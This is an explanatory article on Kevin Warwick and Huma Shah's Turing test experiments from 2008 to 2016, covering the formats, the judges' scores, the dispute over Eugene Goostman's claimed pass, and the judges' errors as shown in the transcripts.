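# Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah's Turing Test Experiments, 2008 to 2016

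## Turing's imitation game and how Warwick and Shah came to stage it

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can hold a typed conversation well enough for people to take it for a human. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". Between 2008 and 2014, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and Huma Shah, who wrote her doctorate on deception in Turing tests, staged three public series of these tests in England. The machines were chatbots, programs written to converse. Warwick and Shah published the scores and many of the transcripts, and in 2016 they published a book about the tests. After the third series, it was announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the test. The dispute that followed was largely about how to interpret a few sentences Turing wrote.

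### Turing's descriptions of the game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, all the players are human. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to decide which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although the man can always claim to be the truthful one. The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't use tone of voice as a clue. If asked about the length of his hair, the man might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long.

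Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part as when the game was played between a man and a woman. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part (B) to a man, which made the game a contest between a machine and a human being. Warwick and Shah staged this version.

Typed text disguises voices and also separates physical from intellectual capacities. Turing wanted a sharp line between the two, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Within those limits, the interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem and a sum. The witness answers the sum after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, which fits Turing's later remark that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes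 in arithmetic.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would make the "right identification" no more than 70 per cent of the time. Warwick and Shah take the mark used in their later experiments from this prediction, though whether Turing meant 30 per cent as a pass mark is disputed.

Turing had the idea for the imitation game before his 1950 paper. Shah (2016), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, traces it to his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, and Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, finds a restricted form of the test in that report's closing paragraphs.

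Turing returned to the game in a radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC broadcast it on 14 and 23 January 1952. In this version a jury replaces the lone interrogator and judges many times, sometimes dealing with a real man. Turing said that the jurors should not be experts on machines, and that the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of them. According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, the script let the judge ask "anything" and let the machine use all sorts of tricks to seem more like a man. Turing also thought it would take at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, whereas in 1950 he had allowed fifty years for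 a machine to fool an average interrogator some of the time.

### Two formats and two kinds of error

Warwick and Shah drew two formats from these texts. In a simultaneous comparison test, the three-player game of 1950, one judge questions two hidden partners at once, normally a human and a machine, and decides what each is. In a one-to-one test, the judge questions a single hidden partner. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) derives this second format from the 1952 broadcast and so calls it "jury service".

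Shah (2016), in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*, also calls the one-to-one test "viva voce". The phrase occurs in Turing's 1950 paper, in his reply to Jefferson, who had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing pointed out that people already play the game "with the player B omitted" to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learned it parrot fashion. He then imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that it wouldn't scan and, when asked about "a winter's day", that nobody wants to be compared to one.

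In a one-to-one test the machine has only to seem human, but in a simultaneous test the judge compares it with a particular person, so it benefits if that person is dull or evasive. In *Into the Intro*, the introduction to their book, Shah and Warwick (2016) regard this direct comparison as one of the main features of the test. They also count an unsure verdict, where the judge cannot say which partner is which, as a point for the machine.

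In Turing's game, player B tries to help the interrogator guess correctly, whereas Warwick and Shah asked their hidden humans only to be themselves. Shah recalls that judges who had guessed wrongly asked afterwards whether the humans had been told to act like machines, which they had not. But a person who is just chatting has less reason to prove they are human than a player trying to help the judge, so the machines' task was probably somewhat easier than in the game Turing described.

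The confederate effect occurs when a judge mistakes a hidden human for a machine. In *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests*, Shah and Warwick (2010) repeat a case from 1991 in which judges rated a woman a machine because they thought no human could produce long, well-written paragraphs at dictation speed with no typing errors, as she had. The Eliza effect is the opposite error, in which a judge mistakes a machine for a human. It is named after Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the mid-1960s, which kept users talking by turning their statements back into questions. In one of the 2014 conversations that Shah and Warwick print, the judge mistook Eugene Goostman, a program that poses as a 13-year-old Ukrainian, for a teenage boy whose first language was not English.

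A judge who compares a machine and a human simultaneously can misidentify both. *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009) describes a journalist who mistook the chatbot Eugene Goostman for the human, and the human, a non-native speaker of English, for the machine.

### The Loebner Prize

Warwick and Shah both came to Turing tests through the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the chatbot that its judges found most human-like. Hugh Loebner, who paid the prize money through his company, launched it in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. Contests ran from 1991 to 2019. The winner received a bronze medal and, usually, a few thousand dollars. Nobody won the two larger prizes Loebner offered, which were $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a human in text and $100,000 for one that could also handle pictures and sound.

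Warwick served as a judge in 2001, when the tests were one-to-one, and again in 2006, when they were simultaneous comparisons. Shah attended the 2003 contest at the University of Surrey and, as she later wrote, felt that "tweaking that format could produce some interesting data". She helped bring the contest to University College London in 2006 and then designed all three of the later experiments.

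The format was already changing without her influence. In the first contests, each hidden partner, human or machine, named one topic and the judges had to keep to it. Under that rule, a program deceived half the judges in 1991. Conversation became unrestricted in 1995. The judges questioned one partner at a time from 1991 to 2003, and compared pairs from 2004. Accounts by Shah and by Warwick and Shah show that the time allowed and the number of judges also varied.

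| Contest | Format | Time for questions | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | One-to-one | 5 minutes per partner | 9 |
| 2004 to 2007 | Simultaneous comparison | More than 20 minutes per pair | 4 each year |
| 2008 final | Simultaneous comparison | 5 minutes per pair | 24 |
| 2009 | Paired comparison | 10 minutes per pair | 4 |

For 2010 Loebner raised the time again, to 25 minutes. He had also changed the display in 2006 to show judges each character as the hidden partner typed it.

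This inconsistency is Shah and Warwick's first complaint, and they give it as one reason for the prize's unpopularity. They thought four judges were far too few, since Turing's "average interrogator" required many people from a cross-section of society, while Loebner preferred journalists. When more than four programs entered, Loebner picked the finalists himself, but Shah and Warwick wanted people unconnected with the contest to do it. They believed the character-by-character display had put developers off entering in 2007, a year for which no scores exist. They also objected that Loebner paid nothing towards the host's costs. They thought the field needed a sponsor on the scale of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had paid for a successful race between driverless cars in 2007.

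Shah and Warwick wrote this as former organisers of the contest, and some of it is personal (they accuse Loebner of "self-aggrandisement"), but the rule changes are on record and make it hard to compare scores from different years. Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, went further. He called the entries Eliza clones and advised newcomers never to try anything innovative, because no one who did had ever won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports wide agreement that developers built their programs only to win the yearly prize, with no thought of passing Turing's test. More judges and steadier rules would not have changed the developers' aim.

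### Five minutes instead of twenty

When the University of Reading took on the 2008 contest, Loebner let Warwick and Shah design it. They kept the simultaneous comparison and cut the time to five minutes. Shah says they did this because Turing had written of "five minutes", which they took to mean a game of first impressions, and because they felt the machines were not yet ready for twenty minutes or more beside a human. Scores from these tests are therefore for an easier task than the one Loebner had been setting.

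To support the second reason, Shah notes that the highest mark any judge gave a machine fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. She attributes the fall to the move away from the five-minute, one-to-one tests of 2003. This is weak evidence, because the 2004 and 2006 contests both used long paired conversations. Something else must account for at least part of the fall, perhaps the new display or a different panel of judges.

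Warwick and Shah (2016) give a more scientific rationale in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, citing psychological research on first impressions and on "thin slices", short samples of behaviour from which people form a judgement. They wanted to find out whether five minutes of conversation was enough to tell a machine from a human.

Warwick and Shah also ran a preliminary round of one-to-one tests online in June and July 2008, with thirteen machines and more than a hundred judges aged 8 to 64. This partly addressed their own complaint that panels were small and unrepresentative. In the final, they included control pairs, in which both hidden partners were human or both were machines, without telling the judges. A judge who answered "one of each" every time would get these wrong. The machine pairs were included partly to fill the places of a finalist that could not attend. According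 to Warwick and Shah, no earlier Turing test had included such controls.

### The three events and the book

The Reading final, part of the 18th Loebner Prize, took place on 12 October 2008 with five machines. The second series took place on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where he had worked. The third ran at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, to mark sixty years since Turing's death.

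Cambridge University Press published *Turing's Imitation Game: Conversations with the Unknown* in the autumn of 2016. The book grew out of Shah's doctoral thesis at Reading, *Deception-detection and Machine Intelligence in Practical Turing Tests*. Its opening chapter, *Turing the Man* (Warwick and Shah, 2016), leaves a full account of Turing's life to his biographers and draws on his lectures and the memories of people who knew him. Warwick and Shah interviewed two of these people, John Westcott and Giles Brindley, who, like Turing, had belonged to the Ratio Club, an informal group of British cybernetics researchers.

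Part One covers Turing's ideas on machine thinking, the history of artificial intelligence, the controversy over the game, chatbots from Eliza to Eugene Goostman, and the early practical tests. Part Two has a chapter on each of the three events and a final chapter on the reaction to the 2014 announcement. Interviews with chatbot developers, including Rollo Carpenter of Cleverbot, Fred Roberts of Elbot and Robby Garner of JFRED, appear between the chapters on 2012 and 2014. Transcripts appear throughout the book, and the authors often invite readers to guess which partner was the machine before giving the answer.

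Shah recommends the book to A-level and university students and their teachers in computing, linguistics, psychology, philosophy and the study of cybercrime. *Talking to technology with the Turing Test* (2016), a press release from Coventry University, the authors' employer at the time, lists a narrower readership of undergraduates in artificial intelligence, engineering and computer science. A philosopher who reviewed the book for the San Francisco Book Review found it enlightening, but slow going in the more technical passages.

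## How many judges were deceived in 2008, 2012 and 2014

According to the organisers, the most successful machine deceived 3 out of 12 judges in 2008 (Elbot), 29 per cent in 2012 (Eugene Goostman) and 10 out of 30 in 2014 (Eugene Goostman again). In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) describe this as steady improvement and treat the last score as a pass because it is above 30 per cent. But the three events had different designs, and the scores don't all count the same thing.

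Shah and Warwick, in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, report a total of 426 tests with more than 80 judges. The table breaks these down. The 12 machine pairs in 2008 and the 7 out of 24 in 2012 do not appear in the published accounts and were worked out from the experiments' designs.

| | 2008 final | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Machine beside a human | 60 | 60 | 150 |
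| Two humans | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| Two machines | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| One-to-one with a machine | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| One-to-one with a human | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All tests | 96 | 180 | 150 |
| Best machine's score | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

### Reading, 2008

Warwick and Shah chose six of the thirteen machines in the online round for the final, inviting those that had most often scored 50 or more for conversational ability. Five took part: Elbot, Eugene Goostman, Brother Jerome, Jabberwacky and Ultra Hal. The sixth, Alice, dropped out because it wasn't ready in time, according to an Associated Press report carried by IOL.

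Of the 96 tests in the final, 24 paired two humans. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Deception-detection and machine intelligence in practical Turing tests* (2010), reports 60 that paired a human with a machine, so the remaining 12 must have paired two machines. This fits the number of machines, because six machines meeting 12 judges each would have needed 72 tests beside a human. When Alice dropped out, its 12 places went to tests pairing Elbot with Eugene, the two highest scorers from the online round.

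Shah's thesis gives the machines a deception rate of 8.33 per cent in the 60 human-machine tests, or five deceptions. Elbot, written by Fred Roberts of Artificial Solutions, was responsible for three and won the bronze medal. Shah (2009), in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*, credits Eugene with a fourth, in which the Times journalist took it for a human. She does not say which program was responsible for the fifth.

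After the 2014 event, Shah gave a different figure for Eugene, writing that it had convinced 25 per cent of the judges in 2008, which would be 3 out of 12. With Elbot's three, that would make six deceptions, one more than her thesis allows, so Eugene can have had two at most. The later figure may count something else, such as unsure verdicts or results from the machine pairs, but Shah more likely gave Elbot's score to Eugene by mistake. Her first figure is the better one to use because she posted it three days after the final.

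With so few deceptions, one hidden human could make a large difference. At least two of the five involved the same woman, the non-native speaker of English whom the journalist took for the machine. Another judge also took her for the machine when she appeared beside Elbot, although a judge who compared her with Ultra Hal identified both correctly. If someone else had taken her place, Elbot might have deceived two judges instead of three. If it had deceived four, it would have scored 33 per cent. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* acknowledges that no machine reached 30 per cent that year.

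In 12 of the 24 human pairs, a judge correctly recognised someone as human but got that person's sex wrong, which also suggests how little judges can learn in five minutes.

### Bletchley Park, 2012

Scott Jensen, who had judged in the 2008 online round, commented under Shah's post that he found the results of the final hard to believe and that none of the programs could have fooled him. In one of his tests, he typed "My car is red. What color is my car?" and asked for the colour again in a later message. Only Eugene had passed. He thought simultaneous comparison favoured the machines because the judge had to keep track of two conversations. Shah replied that it was harder for both the judge and the machine, because the judge was comparing the machine with a human.

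Neither of them had evidence from the two formats run under the same conditions, but the Bletchley Park event supplied some. *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, by Shah, Warwick and colleagues, describes five sessions of six rounds, with six judges working at once. In each round, two judges compared a machine with a human and one questioned a machine alone. The other three tests were controls. The organisers asked the 25 hidden humans not to help the machines by sounding like one, and showed them the chatbot reply "I can't deal with that syntactic variant yet" as an example of what to avoid.

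| Verdict on the machine | One-to-one (30 tests) | Simultaneous (60 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (13.3%) |
| Unsure | 2 (6.7%) | 0 |
| All wrong verdicts | 7 (23.3%) | 8 (13.3%) |

The judge thought both partners were human in four of the eight simultaneous deceptions, and mistook the machine for the human and the human for the machine in the other four. Shah and colleagues concluded that simultaneous comparison was almost twice as difficult for the machines.

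There were too few tests to show that one format was harder than the other. A chi-square test, calculated here from the published counts, gives a p-value of about 0.23, meaning that if the formats were equally hard, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The two unsure verdicts account for most of the gap. Without them, the rates are 16.7 and 13.3 per cent, and p rises to about 0.67. If the true rates were 23 and 13 per cent, an experiment would need roughly 230 tests in each format to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. These calculations overstate how much the tests can show, because they treat every test as independent although the same judges and machines took part repeatedly.

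Judges also spent five minutes with a machine tested alone, but only about half that with a machine in a pair. They did not always divide their time evenly. In one test, the judge had seven exchanges with the machine and three with the human. A shorter conversation gives a chatbot fewer chances to slip up, which should have helped the machines in the paired tests. If it did, having a human there for comparison may be a bigger obstacle than the raw figures suggest. Shah and colleagues asked whether paired tests should last twice as long or allow a fixed number of questions. By 2015, however, Warwick and Shah were saying that the 2012 work had shown that the three-player test was stricter.

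*Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (Owano, 2012) reported that Eugene won at Bletchley Park, in a contest the organisers billed as the biggest Turing test ever staged. Shah gave Eugene's score as 29.17 per cent. This can't be a percentage of the 30 judges, because it would come to 8.75 people, but it matches 7 out of 24. The design suggests that the 24 were the judges who met Eugene beside a human or another machine. If the five machines shared the tests equally, each met 12 judges beside a human, 12 beside another machine and 6 alone.

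On this interpretation, half of the tests behind Eugene's score paired two machines. A judge who assumed that every pair included one human would then have had to call one of the machines human, however poor both were. Eugene's 29.17 per cent is therefore doubtful as a middle step between the 2008 and 2014 scores.

### The Royal Society, 2014

For the third event, Warwick and Shah dropped the control pairs and the one-to-one tests. They invited the same five machines as in 2012 and held six sessions over two days, with five judges and five hidden humans in each session. Every judge talked to all five machines and all five humans in their session, one machine and one human at a time. All 30 judges therefore compared each machine with a human, which makes this the best of the three designs for comparing machines.

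The organisers told the judges that each pair contained one human and one machine, but the score sheet let them mark each partner separately as human, machine or unsure, so a judge could call both human. The hidden humans received no payment or other incentive. The software stopped each test after five minutes, and the judge could then reread both conversations before deciding. In the printed transcripts, judges usually sent each partner three to eight messages.

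Eugene deceived 10 of 30 judges (33 per cent), ahead of Elbot with 8 (27 per cent), JFred with 6 (20 per cent), Ultra Hal with 4 (13 per cent) and Cleverbot with 2 (7 per cent). Chance could easily produce Eugene's two-judge lead over Elbot. This fits the assessment in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Eugene was about as poor at imitating human conversation as many other chatbots.

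Cleverbot's results show how much a score can depend on the setting. Shah recounts that its developer, Rollo Carpenter, claimed a rating of 59.3 per cent human from 1,334 votes at an event in Guwahati, India, in 2011. In 2014, only 2 of 30 judges failed to identify it as a machine.

### Readings of "right identification"

Warwick and Shah printed the ten conversations after which the judge failed to identify Eugene as a machine, along with the verdicts. Six judges called Eugene human and four were unsure. Three other judges identified Eugene as a machine but were wrong or unsure about the human. The remaining 17 identified both correctly.

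| Verdict on Eugene | Called the human "human" | Called the human "machine" | Unsure about the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

Warwick and Shah take Turing's "right identification" to mean identifying the machine. They attribute to Traiger another reading, in which the judge must identify both partners correctly. Warwick and Shah also count unsure verdicts as wrong, which is open to question because an unsure judge has neither identified the machine nor mistaken it for a human. The next table shows the results for the same 30 judges under four possible rules. The last column gives 95 per cent Wilson intervals, calculated from the counts. A Wilson interval is a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result from a small sample.

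| What counts as a wrong identification | Judges | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsure about either partner | 13 | 43% | 27 to 61% |
| Wrong or unsure about the machine (Warwick and Shah's rule) | 10 | 33% | 19 to 51% |
| Called the machine human | 6 | 20% | 10 to 37% |
| Called the machine human and the human a machine | 2 | 7% | 2 to 21% |

Warwick and Shah call their rule strict, and it is stricter than Traiger's reading, which would have given Eugene 43 per cent. But it is lenient in counting unsure verdicts towards Eugene's score, which would otherwise be well below 30 per cent.

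The problem arises partly from the score sheet. In Turing's game the interrogator has to say which of X and Y is which, so the answer is right about both or wrong about both. Four of the 2014 judges called both partners human, which Turing's game does not allow. Nobody knows which partner they or the unsure judges would have picked as the human if forced to choose. If two of those four had picked correctly, and the other six judges counted as deceived had not changed their verdicts, Eugene's score would have been 8 out of 30, or 27 per cent.

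### Whether a machine crossed the 30 per cent mark

By Warwick and Shah's rule, Eugene scored just above 30 per cent in 2014. If one of the four unsure judges had written "machine", the score would have been 9 out of 30, or exactly 30 per cent, which would still satisfy Turing's wording but not Warwick and Shah's requirement of more than 30 per cent. Some of the judges' marks were also hard to interpret. One judge who was unsure about Eugene and another who correctly identified it as a machine both gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

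Thirty judges are too few to establish whether the average interrogator would be wrong more than 30 per cent of the time. Eugene's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 51 per cent, even with the unsure verdicts included. For Elbot, which deceived 3 of 12 judges in 2008, the interval runs from 9 to 53 per cent, so neither result shows whether the program was above or below the 30 per cent mark. A program with a true rate of 25 per cent would deceive 10 or more of 30 judges about one time in five, and with five programs competing in 2014, there were five chances for one to score well by luck.

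Communications of the ACM pointed out that Turing never said how many judges a test would need. By the same calculation, if a third of the judges were deceived, a test would need about 730 judges for the whole confidence interval to be above 30 per cent.

The claim of steady improvement has similar weaknesses. The scores of 25, 29 and 33 per cent belong to two different programs, and the 29 per cent probably includes tests without a human. The 2014 score includes four unsure verdicts, and if only "human" verdicts count, it drops to 20 per cent, below Elbot's score in 2008. Eugene may well have improved, since it deceived one or two of 12 judges in 2008 and six of 30 in 2014, but these numbers are too small to establish that.

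### The persona objection

Critics objected that Eugene's character, a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, excuses its errors. Judges may overlook grammatical mistakes or a misunderstood simple question from a foreign child, though the same errors from an adult native speaker would make them suspicious. If they do, the program's score depends partly on how forgiving the judges are.

Warwick and Shah reply that Eugene does not reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten conversations. They add that a machine needs some sort of character, because judges would otherwise identify it as a machine more easily.

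The transcripts support the first point. Eugene gave its age in one conversation, called itself a little Jewish boy in another and said it was from Odessa in two more. In the other six, the judge learned neither its age nor its country. Yet some judges guessed much of the character on their own. Of the six who called Eugene human, four took it for a non-native speaker of English, though it had told only one of them where it came from. Two of the four also thought they were talking to a teenager. Eugene's odd English was apparently enough to suggest a foreigner, so the persona could have excused its mistakes even when Eugene didn't mention being foreign. That can't explain every case, because one judge thought Eugene was an adult native speaker.

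Warwick and Shah's *Intelligent Agents* prints a 2012 conversation that shows the persona more openly. Eugene says that "Zhenya" is short for its name in Russia and Ukraine. When the judge asks whether it comes from either place, it replies "Agree" and remarks that the conversation is fruitful. The judge was certain that Eugene was human.

Turing allowed the machine to use tricks, so Eugene's persona didn't break his rules. How much the persona added to the score is unknown. Warwick and Shah put having a character first in their list of tactics that helped Eugene. John Barnden, an AI researcher who was a judge in 2012, was more cautious. He pointed out that testing whether personality gave Eugene its advantage would require comparing it with a version of the same program that had its personality suppressed. None of the three events included such a comparison.

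## What the transcripts show about judges' mistakes

Warwick and Shah went back to the conversations to find out why judges made mistakes, since the scores show only how many they made. In their report on the Royal Society tests, they print both halves of the ten tests in which Eugene Goostman escaped detection and suggest a reason for each verdict. They admit that some of this is "guess work", since they are trying to work out what another person was thinking.

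Warwick and Shah had little evidence to test their guesses about why judges made mistakes. On the score sheet, judges gave a verdict, a mark for humanlike conversation and, if they thought a partner was human, that person's sex, age group and native language, but they weren't asked for their reasons. Warwick and Shah also looked only at Eugene's successes. They think Eugene did well by asking questions and changing the subject, but it may have done so just as often in the 20 unprinted conversations after which judges identified it as a machine.

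The reason Warwick and Shah suggest for a judge's mistake sometimes doesn't fit the transcript. A robotics expert took Eugene for a human after asking its height, weight, sex and age. According to Warwick and Shah, Eugene kept asking questions until the judge gave in and responded. But in the printed conversation, Eugene asks where the judge comes from and what the judge does for a living, and the judge answers neither question.

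Two of their papers also give different accounts of the procedure. According to one, judges could reread both conversations before deciding. But Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, write that the screen cut off after five minutes and judges had to rely on instinct. If so, a striking remark probably influenced judges more than it would have if they could have reread it.

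Warwick and Shah planned to have new judges assess the 2014 transcripts without knowing the original verdicts. They also describe a similar but much smaller check of a 2008 conversation with two women, one of whom the judge had mistaken for a man. Two professors later read the transcript. One also took the woman for a man, and the other thought she was not human.

### The dispute over the 2008 final

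Three judges in the Reading final, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli, blamed the errors on other judges' questions. In *Turing's Imitation Game: Still an Impossible Challenge for All Machines and Some Judges* (2009), they wrote that a couple of questions had usually been enough to expose a machine. They gave all the machines they tested a score of zero.

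They had two rules for a good question. The answer should be as informative as possible, as in twenty questions, so "Are you a computer?" fails because a human and a machine can both say no. A partner should also need to understand the question to answer it, which rules out "What do you do for a living?" because a program can store a reply. Their own questions included whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford, and how the colour red smells.

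Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli also objected to untrained judges. They argued that a test should be tougher when more depends on it, just as a nuclear power station gets stricter checks than a home's central heating. They could not see why the "man in the street" should assess intelligence, even if Turing had suggested it.

Floridi's main example was a question about shaking hands, which appears in round 13 of the final in the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008). The judge asked both partners whose hand was being held if they shook hands. The human, who Floridi later learned was Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, replied that the test's conditions ruled out hand-holding. The chatbot Jabberwacky replied, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." In the next round a judge, probably one of Floridi's colleagues, opened with the same question. The human answered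 "Yours, naturally" and Jabberwacky brought up déjà vu.

The rest of Floridi's account matches the log less well. He and his colleagues wrote that he next asked how many CDs would fit in a jewellery box, and that the human gave some explanation while the computer failed badly. In the log, he asks only the human this question. The third question in their account was about what was wrong with a sentence that named Manchester and Liverpool among the capitals of the UK. In the log, he asks only Jabberwacky, which answers that the fourth Gospel was the best. So only the handshake question allows a direct comparison between the human and the computer.

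In *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, Shah and Warwick (2010) replied that the three had taken part in only 9 of the 96 tests and had identified their partners correctly in less than 56 per cent of those 9, which must mean 5. Several times they had mistaken a machine for a human or a human for a machine without realising it. Shah and Warwick blamed a style of questioning that used "power over solidarity". In linguistics, a speaker uses power by controlling an exchange and solidarity by treating the other person as an equal.

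Shah and Warwick are more reliable than Floridi on the number of correct verdicts, because they had the score sheets, and the mistake about the jewellery box suggests that Floridi was relying on memory. Their figure of five out of nine undermines his group's claim that good questions made identification easy, but it does not show that the questions caused the errors. It is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from 27 to 81 per cent, and at least one of the nine tests was a control pair, which could mislead a judge however good the questions were. Turilli correctly decided that both of his partners in that test were machines, which is how the group discovered that such pairs existed.

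The transcripts contain evidence for both styles. The handshake question separated Jabberwacky from two humans. But in round 16 another judge asked Jabberwacky what it did for a living, one of the questions Floridi's group called useless. It gave a stored reply, that it made software. The judge then asked an ordinary follow-up, what sort of software, and its answer, "Soup? Taco ain't a soup," exposed it as a machine.

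A puzzle can also fail because of the human's answer. In 2014 a Fellow of the Royal Society asked both partners what emotion might go with an upside-down letter "i", which looks like an exclamation mark. The human said "Vengeance", and Elbot said a processor assigned its emotions. The judge was unsure about both.

Warwick and Shah report that the two most successful judges in 2012 were an adult and a young teenager, neither of them an expert. But Warwick and Shah also think a machine would be unlikely to deceive 30 per cent of a jury of twelve computer scientists, and so they concede much of Floridi's point. No one has compared the two styles by randomly assigning judges to them.

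### The livelier partner

Shah and colleagues print three simultaneous tests from 2012 in which the machine talked more than the human. Judge J1 asked a riddle about colours, and the machine replied that it had no true sense of colour. It later told J1 a joke about a robot whose doctor says its bad arm is fine but the rest of it needs replacing. The human claimed to be named Buzz, after a lawnmower. J1 judged both to be human. Judge J2 asked a machine, evidently Eugene, whether it played an instrument, and it said that its guinea pig squealed Beethoven's "Ode to Joy". The human talked about films and trains. J2 got both partners wrong. Judge J13 asked both partners whether they preferred a dress or trousers for work. The human replied "that really would be telling", and the machine said it was too young to earn money. J13 took the machine for a human.

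Shah and colleagues suggest that a judge who finds one conversation interesting may neglect the other. J1 sent seven messages to the machine and three to the human, and J13 sent six to the machine and four to the human. J2 sent five to each but still made the worst error of the three judges. In 2014, the judge who mistook Elbot for a human sent six messages to Elbot and three to the human, and another judge sent seven to JFred and four to the human. Both judges also mistook the human for a machine.

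These counts may reflect typing speed more than interest. The machine answered J13 within 13 seconds every time, while the human took up to 29. A partner who replies sooner will get the next question sooner, even from a judge equally interested in both. Warwick and Shah acknowledge that they didn't measure typing speed in 2014.

Some judges were also easier to deceive than others. One judge in 2014 was unsure about Eugene and took JFred for a human, and another took both programs for humans. Explanations based on one chatbot's tactics may leave out these differences between judges.

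### Dull and evasive humans

Warwick and Shah often blame judges' mistakes on the hidden human. In one 2014 test, a judge asked the human for their worst memory, and the human described disappointing exam results. When the judge asked Eugene, the machine, what it had for breakfast, it called the question "the third degree". The judge, an actress and writer, took Eugene for the human and the human for a machine. Warwick and Shah's only criticism of the human's answers was that they were "perhaps a bit dull".

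The humans' dull answers can't fully explain the judges' mistakes. In six of the ten conversations in which Eugene escaped detection, the judge correctly recognised the human, even in some where Warwick and Shah call the human's answers boring or lame.

Evasive answers more obviously led judges to mistake humans for machines. Also in 2014, a judge called Jane asked a hidden human's name, and the human said they didn't know. Jane asked what her own name was, got the right answer at the second attempt, and then asked for the human's name again, but the human still said they didn't know. Jane decided this was a machine and gave it 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. She decided that the chatbot JFred, which had told her that everything about her screamed "warning: Child", was a man, probably American.

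The organisers may have caused this error themselves, because they asked the hidden humans not to reveal their identity or personal information. Someone who takes that literally will refuse to give a name, and will then sound like a program with no stored answer. Hill's *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?* finds no discussion of what instructions the hidden human should receive, including whether to answer personal questions.

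### Assumptions about what any human knows

Judges sometimes asked about a fact they thought everyone knew and treated ignorance of it as a sign that they were talking to a machine. Warwick and Shah call these assumptions prejudiced, citing their own 2014 paper *Assumption of knowledge and the Chinese room in Turing test interrogation*.

The clearest case is from the 2008 final. The Times journalist who mistook Eugene for a human asked his other partner, a woman, what she thought of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice-president. When she said she hadn't heard of Palin, he asked what she had been doing for the last two months and decided she was a machine. As Shah and Warwick point out, he never asked Eugene about Palin, so he had no answer to compare with hers. Floridi's question about the jewellery box has the same problem.

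The judge can also be the one who lacks knowledge. At Bletchley Park in 2012, a judge typed "I'm good" and the hidden human, Kevin Warwick, asked whether that was a name, as in *The Good Life*, a British sitcom about a couple called Tom and Barbara Good. The judge didn't recognise the reference and classified Warwick as a machine. According to Warwick and Shah, none of the six judges who questioned him that day decided he was human.

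Another 2012 judge typed the Italian word "pastasciutta" and asked whether anything in it was familiar, wanting the human to notice "pasta". The human replied that he could see no sexual aspect, playing on an old meaning of "familiar", and the judge called him a machine. The human was probably Warwick again, because *Machine humour* (Shah and Warwick, 2016) cites the study of his case when discussing this exchange. If so, two of Shah and Warwick's main examples of a misjudged human come from an organiser who knew how chatbots talk and what judges look for. His results are a poor guide to how often judges misjudge ordinary people.

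A hidden human's ignorance didn't always lead the judge to the wrong verdict. A third judge in 2012 questioned a human who didn't know what a limerick was and could name only film series when asked for a favourite actor, but the judge still identified them as human.

### Lies

In *Effects of lying in practical Turing tests* (2014), Warwick and Shah examine lies told by humans and machines at Bletchley Park. Their broad definition of lying includes white lies and false statements that the speaker may believe.

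In one conversation, a judge asked a hidden human about the Euro 2012 football tournament. The human claimed to be following it closely and to be Cristiano Ronaldo. The judge correctly decided that this was a person, perhaps because the claim to be Ronaldo was obviously a joke. Another hidden human claimed to have no name, did not recall ever going to school or working, and denied having been to Bletchley Park, where the test was taking place. The judge called this person a machine. Warwick and Shah think the human may have taken the question to mean earlier visits, in which case the answer was honest.

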